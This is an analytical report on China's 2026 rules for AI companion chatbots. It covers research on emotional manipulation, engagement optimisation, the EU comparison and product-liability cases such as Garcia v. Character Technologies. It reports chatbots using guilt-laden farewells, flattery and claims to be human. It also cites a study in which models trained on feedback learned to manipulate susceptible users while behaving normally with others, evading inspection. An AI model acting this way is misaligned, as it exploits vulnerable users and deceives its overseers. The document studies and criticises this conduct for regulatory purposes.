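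When the chatbot used tactics, they were more often pleasant than unpleasant. In emotional problems, it tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies and guilty in only 5%. Over three-quarters of people in every manipulated group called the chatbot helpful. Some noticed an ulterior motive, but in emotional problems fewer than one in ten mentioned it. An inspector who searched conversations only for guilt and threats would miss most of this manipulation.

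The study probably overstates how often people would choose badly in real life, since nobody lost any money and the problems belonged to imaginary users. It could also understate the risk to fragile people, because the researchers screened out those with mental health conditions. The researchers also decided in advance which options were harmful, while a regulator applying item 6 has no such list.

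Larger experiments in 2026 use real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an eBook to keep, using either ordinary search or one of five leading models, two of them Chinese. The conditions ranged from open advertising to covert steering towards sponsored titles. The study recorded whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they noticed the steering, and whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar. The last measure is a clever way to approach the problem of unreasonable decisions, because it doesn't require an official to judge which books are worth choosing. If steered readers take the dollar more often than others do, the steering led them to something they didn't much want.

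*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers finance, health and public policy in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Item 6 requires proof of both, but a provider can break Article 19 even if the tactic fails.

Evidence on how easily chatbots change behaviour is mixed. Across four experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled people, mostly on British policy questions but in one case on giving real money to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants chose how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much they gave, compared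 with having no discussion. The results may differ because AI was used to persuade people in the first paper and to advise them in the second, which again makes the provider's aim important.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to testing the control of users' psychology in Article 10. Fifty-three people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and others with a chatbot that didn't. The first chatbot shifted their judgements in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to 1.0 to 2.1. How severely they would punish wrongdoing did not change. They didn't realise what the chatbot was doing, and liked both chatbots equally. Effects this large in so few people need replicating, especially since persuasion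 usually fades with time. But if the findings are replicated, a companion chatbot that talks to someone every night could change what they value without inducing a decision that item 6 would cover.

### The EU's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the nearest foreign equivalent to item 6.

| Element | China: Article 8, item 6 | EU: Article 5(1)(a) |
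|---|---|---|
| Systems | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Any AI system |
| Method | Emotional manipulation or similar means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Provider's purpose | Not mentioned | Distorting behaviour may be the objective or just the effect |
| Decision | Unreasonable | One the person would not otherwise have taken, because the technique appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision |
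| Harm | Damage to lawful rights and interests, with no minimum | Significant harm, which has happened or is reasonably likely |
| Who suffers it | The user | The person, someone else or a group |

The EU rule depends on what the person would have done without the technique, not on whether their decision was reasonable. That is hard to prove, but it is at least a question of fact. The rule also explicitly covers deception, so it could apply to a chatbot that lies about an investment without appealing to the user's emotions.

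The EU prohibition sets a higher threshold than item 6 because the harm must be significant, so coaxing a user into a gift worth a few euros would not qualify. But it also covers likely harm, so a European regulator could act before anyone lost money, whereas item 6 seems to require that a user has already suffered damage. The EU prohibition also protects third parties, such as a woman whose husband gives away the family's savings at a chatbot's urging.

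De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of techniques that override choice. They may well be right, but the Act also requires significant harm, and delaying someone by a minute doesn't cause it. Doing so every night might, if the person sleeps badly and loses a job as a result. China's Article 19 is much stricter about a single goodbye.

### Four characters

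A chatbot character might ask a user to buy it a virtual necklace for 30 yuan. If it asks once, shows the price and accepts a refusal cheerfully, this is ordinary selling. If it says that anyone who loved it would buy the necklace, the method is manipulative, but one necklace is hardly an unreasonable purchase for most adults. Buying one every night, however, costs 10,950 yuan a year, which could be a serious loss to someone on a low wage, even though no single purchase looks unreasonable. A regulator should therefore add up the spending and check whether the character asks more often when the user is upset.

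Suppose another character spends months talking about the flat it will one day share with the user, then recommends a risky fund as the way to pay for it, and its provider earns a commission. This resembles a romance scam, and all four elements are present once the user loses money. If the character instead suggests a cheap, diversified fund that happens to fall, there is no manipulation, even though the user loses money. A biased recommendation made without any emotional appeal is harder to classify. A regulator might argue that the months of affection were themselves the manipulation, because they are why the user believed the recommendation. Besides item 6, Article 31 requires a companion that offers financial services to follow the financial regulators' rules, and Article 13 requires the provider to step in when it finds that a user faces, or has suffered, a major loss of property.

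A third character urges a user to leave her job. If she has described a bullying manager and the character says she deserves better and asks about her savings, it is persuading her, perhaps rightly. But telling her that anyone with self-respect would resign tonight uses shame to rush her. The provider gains nothing obvious from her resignation, so this pressure might not count as manipulation under the definition used by Sabour and colleagues. It does under Noggle's definition, because she has no good reason to feel ashamed. Damage is harder to establish, because although she has lost her wages, she gave up the job herself and may be glad in a year. Unless the decision has clearly ruined her, a regulator would struggle to call it unreasonable.

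The last character only says that it will miss the user. This breaks neither rule, because the character doesn't ask for a decision, nobody loses anything, and the user is free to leave. A user who has chosen a fictional companion knows roughly how seriously to take such a line, though some people would object that it is a lie, since a chatbot probably doesn't miss anyone. The same words would be harder to defend in a notification sent at one in the morning, an hour after the user had said goodnight, with a button to resume the chat.

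## Engagement as a forbidden goal of the service

To apply item 5 or 6 of Article 8, a regulator has to find users whose relationships or interests have suffered. A provider can break the second paragraph of Article 10 without harming any users, by making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. The list of goals ends with "etc." (等), so a regulator could extend it to similar ones.

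The rules don't list engagement as a forbidden goal, so a company may want people to enjoy its app and come back. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the rules as prohibiting AI systems from encouraging addictive use, which is close to the rules' wording. The rules are harder to apply to a company that doesn't aim at dependence but trains its chatbot to increase something that tends to accompany it, such as minutes of chat.

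The same paragraph requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. The Measures don't explain what boundary guidance involves, but it might mean a character that won't promise to be the user's only friend, or that encourages them to go to a party. The December draft also explicitly required providers to assess how dependent their users were. The final text drops that sentence, but it would be hard for providers to warn of dependence without checking for it.

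In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), 张颖 (Zhang Ying) suggests monitoring the length of single conversations, the frequency of certain emotional words and the share of negative feedback. Zhang also warns that such data may not distinguish a user absorbed in philosophy from one who is dependent. Companies already track session length, usually because they want it to rise. A provider that takes the warning duty seriously will therefore have figures suggesting which users are dependent, and will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

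### From "design objectives" to "service objectives"

The draft forbade providers to adopt these goals as "design objectives" (设计目标). The final text changes this to "service objectives" (服务目标), as quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily's *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026), and the Japanese translation matches. The CAC also removed "design" from the article's first paragraph. A service's life cycle now begins with deployment rather than design, and providers have to deploy safety measures together with the service's functions, rather than design them together as the draft required.

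Three removals in one article look deliberate, but the reason is unclear. Some may have been made because the final Measures cover only services, while the draft also covered products.

The change narrows what the clause covers before launch and probably widens what it covers afterwards. If designers plan an addictive character but the company fixes it before release, the service never had the forbidden goal. But if an app starts out harmless and a new manager later begins choosing characters by how many users they keep, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the original design. A company that licensed its model and characters can't use that defense either, because it still runs a service with a goal, even though it designed very little.

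Lawyers still describe the clause in terms of design. Latham & Watkins paraphrases the final version as a rule that providers "must not design services to" do these things. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 法治日报 that companies may not adopt them as their "product design orientation". This description is mostly harmless, because a service's goals usually show in its design, but it matters to anyone looking for a design standard in the wording of Article 10.

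### How engagement enters a companion product

The most direct way to pursue engagement is to train the chatbot for it. A company can use its customers' behaviour as the training signal instead of paying people to compare replies, counting a reply as good if the user writes back and bad if they leave. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, described a system of this kind in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company trained a scoring model on users' behaviour, and the chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention (the share of users who come back) rose by more than 30%.

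This doesn't mean the system made characters clingy. In the goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. The company may have changed its system in the two years between the papers. Training for engagement can also make a character funnier or better at telling stories.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real people may be harder to read than simulated ones, but if this happened in a real app, an inspector who read a random sample of conversations would probably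 miss it.

A company can also select for engagement without any such training, through A/B tests, in which it gives two versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. If it always keeps the version that brings more people back, it selects for engagement just as a reward would. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users in such a test preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released the update even though staff who checked its manner thought something was off.

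Other features operate outside the model itself. Memory discourages switching, because a rival's character would have to get to know the user from scratch, although memory mostly made no difference to attachment in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Proactive messages restart conversations the user had dropped. A streak counts consecutive days of use, so missing a day feels like a loss. Some services charge for intimacy, as Replika did when it sold romantic role-play as part of a subscription.

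None of these features breaks Article 10 by itself. Memory makes a companion chatbot better to talk to, but a streak counter is hard to explain except as a way to bring people back.

The CAC has forbidden companies from making dependence a goal, but they can still collect most of the data they would need to pursue it. Geopolitechs noted that nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on user data unless people opt out, and that feedback from real interactions is among the most valuable signals for improving a model. The CAC also softened the draft's consent rule so that it now covers only sensitive personal information, which probably doesn't include a record that somebody stayed for 40 minutes after a particular reply.

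### A worked example

Suppose that when a user says goodnight, a chatbot drafts two replies and sends the one with the higher score:

score = quality + λ × expected extra minutes

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight that the company puts on each extra minute of chat. In this invented example, a plain farewell has a quality of 0.8 and leads to 2 more minutes of chat, while one that plays on the user's guilt has a quality of 0.6 and leads to 12 more minutes.

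If λ is zero, the plain farewell scores higher. The guilt-laden one scores higher when 0.6 + 12λ is greater than 0.8 + 2λ, or when λ is above 0.02. An engineer might easily choose 0.03 because it sounds small. The plain farewell would then score 0.86 and the guilt-laden one 0.96, so the chatbot would use the guilt-laden farewell with every user who leaves to go to bed, even though nobody at the company chose guilt or dependence as a goal.

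These numbers overstate how long guilt keeps people in a conversation. In the goodbye study, the most effective tactic kept people only about 1.4 minutes longer than a polite farewell. If the loss of quality were the same, λ would have to exceed roughly 0.15 for that tactic to score higher than the polite farewell.

Averages can hide a worse problem, though. Suppose nine users in ten leave after 2 minutes whichever reply they get, while the guilt-laden reply keeps the tenth for 102 minutes. The average is still 12 minutes. A chatbot that can't tell its users apart still chooses guilt only if λ is above 0.02, but one that has learned to recognise the tenth user chooses it for that person whenever λ is above 0.002.

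An engineer who knew about the 0.02 threshold and set λ at 0.01 to be safe would therefore get a chatbot that says a friendly goodnight to nine people but pressures the tenth, who can't resist, to keep talking. Average quality would fall only from 0.80 to 0.78, while average extra time would rise from 2 minutes to 12. Someone who looked only at these averages would probably consider the chatbot a great success and miss the harm to the tenth person.

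An inspector could estimate λ, the weight a company gives each minute of use, from a log of past experiments, even if the company never wrote it down. If the company releases an update that lowers quality by 0.2 and adds 10 minutes, λ is at least 0.02. If it rejects another that lowers quality by 0.3 and adds 5 minutes, λ is at most 0.06. The estimate would be rough, because companies release updates for many reasons and nobody measures quality this precisely.

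### Three readings of "objective"

Whether the company that set λ at 0.03 has broken Article 10 depends on what makes something an objective of the service.

| Reading | What counts as the objective | Evidence a regulator needs | The company with λ at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the company says it wants to achieve | Advertising, business plans, internal targets, staff messages | No breach |
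| Optimised quantity | What its training and release decisions reward | Reward functions, experiment logs, release criteria, bonus schemes | Breach only if minutes stand in for dependence |
| Foreseeable effect | What it could expect the service to do to users | Usage distributions, complaints, its own dependence warnings, published research | Breach if it could expect some users to become dependent |

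The ban is easiest to evade if it is read as covering only a company's stated purpose, because hardly any company would write down that it wants people to become dependent. Internal targets usually concern daily users or retention. Advertising is sometimes more revealing. Zhang Li argues that makers of companion robots should not promise to replace family affection or cure loneliness. A regulator could treat an advertisement that called a chatbot better than a boyfriend as evidence that the service aims to replace social interaction.

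Reading the clause to cover foreseeable effects would make it far too broad. Any popular companion app will make a few people dependent, and Article 18 presupposes this by setting out what providers must do when they find signs of excessive dependence. If foreseeing dependence were enough to violate the clause, nearly every companion app would be illegal, yet the Measures permit such apps and encourage some of them. Regulators would also have little reason to use Article 8's clause on dependence, which requires damage to relationships, because they could use Article 10 without showing that damage.

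The text best supports reading a service's goal as the quantity the company optimises. A goal is what the company steers the service towards, and the company's rewards and release decisions are better evidence of this than its slogans. Taken strictly, though, this reading clears the company in the example, because it was optimising minutes, and people also spend minutes on things they simply enjoy. A regulator would also need to show that the company knew the extra minutes came largely from dependence and kept rewarding them.

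The duty to warn of dependence helps supply that knowledge. 段, 王 and colleagues also advise companies to check during product design for features that substantially affect users' psychology, emotions or behaviour. A written record of that check would later show what the company knew.

Two Chinese commentators offer some support for this combination of optimisation and knowledge. Zhang Ying thinks that whether the Measures cover a service depends more on the provider's intentions and the product's main function than on how people use it. The same approach to Article 10 would count against relying on effects alone. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told Zhong that having pop-ups and a mode for minors doesn't necessarily mean a platform has done its duty. Yao would also consider whether the design induces people to keep interacting and strengthens their dependence,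 and whether the platform acts effectively on the risks it finds. Yao was discussing children, but the test works equally well for adults.

In the example, an inspector would ask for λ, then the test results broken down by type of user, and then the date on which the company first saw those results. The company has a good defence if it stopped rewarding extra minutes soon after noticing the user who stayed for 102 minutes, but not if it saw that figure and raised λ.

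All of this evidence is internal to the company. Usage distributions are much easier to get, because a provider's safety assessment must cover how long people use the service. Regulators may therefore be tempted to infer from heavy use alone that engagement is the goal.

### How companion apps make money

A company's revenue model affects how much weight it puts on engagement, and on which kind.

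| Source of revenue | When the provider earns more | Likely pressure on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | People spend longer in the app | Longer conversations |
| Flat subscription | People keep renewing | Stronger attachment, but not necessarily more chat |
| Gifts, premium voices and other extras | People buy on impulse | Emotional high points, with affection behind a payment |

Unlike social media companies, chatbot companies pay for computing power with every message. In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), the columnist 王智远 (Wang Zhiyuan) argues that companion apps therefore can't rely on the old internet formula of buying users, building up traffic and selling advertisements. With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer is somebody who cares too much about the character to cancel but doesn't chat much. That customer would never see the two-hour reminder, and a company pursuing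 such people could truthfully say that it doesn't maximise time spent.

Companion chatbots are not very lucrative. According to figures that Wang Zhiyuan collected from other sources, Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2025 and revenue of about $30 million, or $1.50 per user. The Chinese company MiniMax's companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, together had about 20 million monthly users, of whom 1.39 million paid, and brought in $18.75 million in three quarters. Paying users spent $5 each on average, compared with $56 for the company's video generator, Hailuo AI. Payments of $5 from 1.39 million people total about $7 million, so much of the revenue presumably came from elsewhere, such as advertising, unless the $5 covers a shorter period.

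Only about 7% of Xingye and Talkie's users pay, and those who do are probably more attached than the rest. A provider that weakened its heaviest users' attachment could therefore lose much of its subscription income, while losing thousands of casual users would cost it little. The main conflict between Article 10 and the business is that the users most in need of protection are also likely to be the best customers.

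### Whether the law is changing the business

Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in 郭's report that the law pushes companies away from extreme immersion and high user stickiness and towards healthy, beneficial interaction with boundaries. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at CCID Consulting whom 钟 quotes, expects companies to move from "traffic thinking" to "product thinking" after higher compliance costs and perhaps an industry shake-out.

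Little has happened since July to support this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed their agent features, but Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). ByteDance was therefore keeping some of this business by moving it to another app.

The closures may not have reduced user engagement much either. Wang Zhiyuan writes, without giving a specific source, that activity and retention hardly changed when Doubao temporarily removed every agent except its main assistant. If this is true, the closure suggests that custom agents weren't worth the cost of compliance, but it says very little about whether ByteDance still pursues retention elsewhere. Wang considers poor economics the real cause of the closures and regulation only the trigger.

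The market may even be giving companies more reason to pursue engagement, because an app that attracts few new users depends more on keeping the ones it has. Xingye's monthly downloads on Apple devices fell by 81% between January and May, before the Measures took effect, while its daily users held steady at about 960,000.

MiniMax's accounts for the first half of 2026 give Chen little support. The share of its revenue from consumer products fell from 70% to 37%, as 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. That share fell because sales to developers and businesses grew eightfold, while consumer revenue itself doubled to $42.6 million. The company attributed the consumer growth partly to greater user engagement and willingness to pay. The period also ended two weeks before the Measures took effect.

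第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports that in August MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, put annual recurring revenue above $800 million, with about 20% of it from consumers. That is roughly $160 million a year from consumers, nearly double the pace of the first half. Recurring revenue is a projection, and the consumer figure includes Hailuo AI and customers abroad, so Xingye could have shrunk in China even as the total grew. Still, these figures give no sign that the law has made MiniMax's consumer business less profitable.

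Total revenue is a poor test of Chen's claim. Better tests are whether the most attached users have spent fewer hours in the app since July, and whether companies still release the updates that bring the most people back. Providers could check both in their own records, but there seem to be no public figures yet.

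## Whether these features are design defects in law

Lawyers and commentators often describe the Measures in the language of product design. Just Security, for example, credits China with recognising emotional dependency as a design risk for people of every age. Treating sycophancy and engagement optimisation as design defects under Chinese law would be a much bigger change. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it, and in many countries a person it injures can claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless.

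The Measures don't make these features design defects in law. They let regulators act against the way a company builds and runs a companion chatbot, but they don't give users a right to compensation. In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled that a generative AI chatbot is a service, not a product.

### What the wording supports

The best argument for the design-defect view comes from the verbs in Article 8. Items 1 to 4 forbid providers from generating certain kinds of content, while items 5 and 6 forbid them from catering, inducing and manipulating, without mentioning content. The Japanese translation keeps this difference. If the CAC had only wanted to ban flattering or manipulative messages, it could have used "generate" there too. A provider could therefore break item 5 through its choice of raters, or through the instructions it gives a character, even if every message looks harmless.

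Latham & Watkins lists all these items under prohibited content. This classification has some logic, because a chatbot can flatter people only through the words it generates, but it would leave items 5 and 6 with little effect against harm that builds up over months.

Conduct is different from design, though. Suppose a marketing manager sends every user a notification in which their favourite character begs them to buy a gift. This could break item 6 if it costs somebody a lot of money, even though the chatbot's design is fine. A chatbot can also be badly designed without breaking the rules. On the most likely reading, a badly sycophantic companion doesn't break item 5 until it damages somebody's relationships.

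Article 10 comes closer to regulating design because it forbids certain goals and makes the provider responsible for safety throughout the life of the service, though the CAC removed the word "design" from the article. Product liability law mostly applies to a product as it was when the maker put it on the market, whereas Article 10 covers every upgrade. This is an advantage in regulating chatbots. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suddenly made an existing service far more sycophantic, and a rule about the original design would have dealt with that clumsily.

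The word "defined" in the claim is also inaccurate, because the Measures do not define excessive catering, emotional dependence or emotional manipulation. Article 10 doesn't mention time spent or return visits. An engineer could not tell from the text how much flattery is too much, or how much weight a company may give to extra chat time.

### What a defect is in Chinese law

Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, a producer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes to others. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault, and Article 1203 lets them claim from the seller instead. The Code doesn't define a defect, so courts use Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, which defines it as an unreasonable danger to people or property. Failing to meet national or industry standards that protect health and safety is also a defect. Neither statute separates design defects from manufacturing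 defects and missing warnings, although Chinese courts and scholars commonly do.

A companion chatbot that encourages a suicidal user could plausibly be an unreasonable danger to people. Item 5 is mainly about a different kind of harm, such as a user drifting away from his friends. That is an important loss, but it isn't an injury or a loss of property. So a companion could violate item 5 without being defective under Article 46, even if a court accepted that it was a product. Savings lost through manipulation, which item 6 covers, fit Article 46's definition better.

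A chatbot that breaks the Measures isn't automatically defective either, because the Measures are not a technical standard. The standards that Fan Kefeng lists as not yet written could matter more. If a national safety standard limited how often a companion may side with the user in a quarrel, a companion that exceeded the limit would be defective under Article 46, provided it counted as a product.

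### Whether a chatbot is a product

The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Product Quality* defines a product as something "processed or manufactured for sale". This definition clearly covers a talking toy, but whether it covers an app that runs on a company's servers is much less clear.

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered the question in what *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) describes as China's first case over a false statement by a generative AI model. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it told him about a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

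He lost. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, and that generative AI is a service under the 2023 regulation, not a product under the Product Quality Law. The user therefore had to prove fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The court gave four reasons for rejecting strict liability:

- The service has no specific, fixed use, and nobody has a workable standard for inspecting its quality.
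- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that a provider's liability depends on its conduct and that errors alone are not enough.

These reasons are weaker for companion apps. A companion app has a fairly specific use, keeping somebody company. The provider can't foresee every sentence but can measure how often the chatbot sides with users, and change its training or instructions if the rate is too high. Quality standards may also be in place within a few years. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the Hangzhou ruling, so one could treat a companion app differently.

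The wording of the Measures makes it harder to argue that a companion app is a defective product. The December draft covered "products or services", but the final text covers only services. The Hangzhou court relied on the 2023 regulation's description of generative AI as a service, and a provider of companion chatbots could now make the same argument from the Measures. However, the CAC probably wasn't thinking about product liability when it made the change, and a departmental rule can't amend the Product Quality Law.

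Chinese scholars disagree about what the law should be. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) argues that a product need not be tangible and that the information an AI system produces may itself be a product. It proposes judging whether a system is unreasonably dangerous partly by how it learns and changes after release, and sometimes presuming causation in the injured person's favour. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* would make fault the basic rule and treat AI providers as a new kind of network service provider, with duties to prevent harm as well as respond to it. The fault rule seems fair for an isolated false answer, but it is harder to defend for a lasting tendency that the company trained into the model and could have measured.

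China's legislature is unlikely to settle this question soon. The 2026 legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee does not list a revision of the Product Quality Law and includes AI legislation only among projects for research and drafting. The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the guidance's 24 articles clarify fault, platform liability and the burden of proof under existing law. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) mentions defects in connection with cars.

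According to CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*, the same guidance makes a provider potentially liable if it learns that its system has generated infringing content and doesn't act in time. This works for a defamatory picture, which somebody can report and the company can delete, but it works badly for a year of flattery, because the person best placed to report the flattery is enjoying it.

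Companion toys and robots are the main exception. They are physical objects made for sale, so the Product Quality Law applies to them. If a talking toy bear makes its owner afraid to leave the house, a court might treat the bear's software as part of the product. But the manufacturer may have changed that software remotely long after the sale. 段, 王 and colleagues list responsibility for a robot's autonomous decisions among the open questions.

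### What a harmed user could claim

Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the Measures hold providers liable for noncompliance, but this liability is to the state. Article 30 provides for warnings, orders and fines, but not for compensating users. Article 21 requires providers to handle and answer complaints, but doesn't give users a right to damages.

Users can still sue under general law, because the Civil Code applies whether or not the Measures cite it. In November 2026, Cui Jingzi, a postdoctoral researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, proposed in 法治日报 how the available claims should work together. The table shows Cui's main categories and adds financial loss, based on the Hangzhou court's reasoning.

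| What happened | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider wrongly cuts off the service or deletes memories it agreed to keep | Breach of contract | Depends on the service agreement |
| The user's health or peace of mind suffers | Tort, based on fault | Compensation for distress requires serious mental harm, not just unhappiness |
| The harm is continuing or imminent | An order to stop it or remove the danger | The user must show a real and pressing threat |
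| The provider misuses personal information | Tort, with fault presumed under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law | The user must still prove damage and causation |
| The user is manipulated into losing money | Tort, based on fault | The loss alone doesn't show that the provider acted unlawfully |

The Measures could help most with proving fault. Cui proposes that courts judge the care a provider owes partly by its duties to identify risks, intervene when necessary and protect data, and that they give these duties important weight. Courts would also consider whether the provider could foresee the harm and whether its precautions worked. Breach of the Measures would then be good evidence of fault, but the user would still have to prove damage and causation. This evidence is essential for a user whose loss is purely financial, because the Hangzhou court held that causing such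 a loss is unlawful only if the provider breached a duty of care.

Here the difference between content and conduct works against the user. The Hangzhou court described a strict duty to screen out information the law forbids, and more flexible duties to warn users and make the service reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 宋 and 吴's report that a provider is at fault as soon as it generates forbidden content. Items 1 to 4 of Article 8 fit this strict duty well. Catering and manipulation, which items 5 and 6 cover, aren't kinds of information, so a court would more likely ask whether the provider took reasonable care. The wording that makes these two items look like design rules may therefore make them harder to use in a private lawsuit.

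Suppose a woman becomes severely depressed after her companion chatbot persuades her to break with her sister. To win in court, she would need the conversations, evidence that the company knew or should have known the chatbot tended to do this, and a medical opinion linking her illness to it. Article 16 lets her copy her own conversations, but the evidence of what the company knew is on its servers. Cui suggests that regulators preserve their technical test reports, interaction logs and records of how the provider handled risks, so that users can submit them to a court or ask the court to obtain them. Both sides could still challenge this material before the court decided what it proved. This proposal is probably Cui's most valuable, since very few users could pay for such an investigation themselves.

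A claimant might win only a modest sum. 徐伟 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages against generative AI providers should be low and should not usually include compensation for distress. One reason is that a chatbot typically shows infringing content to only a few people. That makes sense when a chatbot defames a third party, but not when it harms the user, because a private conversation can hurt the user as much as a public one.

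Getting her subscription fees back might be no easier. Under Article 153 of the Civil Code, a contract can be void if it violates mandatory provisions of laws or administrative regulations. The Measures rank below both, so she would have to argue that the contract offended public order and good morals, or rely on another ground such as fraud.

Chinese courts can examine a product's design without classifying it as defective. Some years ago, the Beijing Internet Court decided a case in which users of an app had created AI companions with the name and pictures of a well-known television presenter. The court held the company responsible because its rules and algorithms had encouraged and organised what the users did, so it was not just a neutral platform. The claimant was the presenter rather than a dependent user, but the same reasoning could apply to a provider whose reward system encourages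 dependence.

### The American tests for a defect

American product liability law is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. California lets claimants use either test. If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's supreme court has favoured the consumer-expectations test.

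Ordinary people expect an AI companion to be nice to them, so mild flattery is unlikely to fail the consumer-expectations test. They probably don't expect it to confirm a paranoid delusion. Hidden manipulation is a stronger case for a defect because users often can't see the danger, as the experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggested.

Engagement optimisation may be easier to challenge under the risk-utility test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewarding a chatbot for extra minutes causes one user in 10,000 to suffer harm worth $500,000, an expected harm of $50 per user. If removing the reward would cost $10 per user in engineering work and lost enjoyment, the company should have removed it. A jury might also doubt that extra minutes benefit a user who was trying to leave. Sycophancy is harder to challenge this way, because the jury would have to weigh the loss of comfort that many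 users want and a more candid chatbot would take away.

Before applying either test, a court must decide whether the chatbot is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that American courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software. The question depends on whether something intangible meets the common-law definition of a product, and the lawyers Segura and Lanphear (2025) discuss recent developments on it. A court that treats AI as a service looks at the conduct of the people who made and deployed it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. The Hangzhou court took much the same approach. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to focus on defects in the AI itself and considers this one of the most promising ways to deal with its harms.

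### Garcia and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The leading case on AI companions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan and colleagues, 2026), a report on American regulation of AI companions, summarises the design features that her complaint attacked. The app showed typing indicators, as if a person were at the other end. The characters used filler words and hesitations, could speak in lifelike voices and often insisted that they were human. The complaint alleged that the company used these features to make users emotionally dependent and keep them on the app longer.

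In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product only to the extent that the alleged defect arose from its design, not from the ideas or expressions in it.

This qualification matters a lot for sycophancy. A typing indicator is plainly part of the app. Flattery results from how the company trained the model, which is a design choice, but it reaches the user as words, and a company will argue that those words are expression. A claimant would do better to challenge the training reward that produced the flattery than to quote the flattering replies. Chinese lawyers face a similar problem in deciding whether item 5 is about content or conduct.

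Character.AI and Google settled the case and four related ones in January 2026, and promised new safety features for users under 18. The ruling had allowed the design claims to go forward, but the settlement ended them before a trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Xin and colleagues therefore go too far when they present this as the first case over a death linked to an AI companion in which a platform accepted substantial responsibility.

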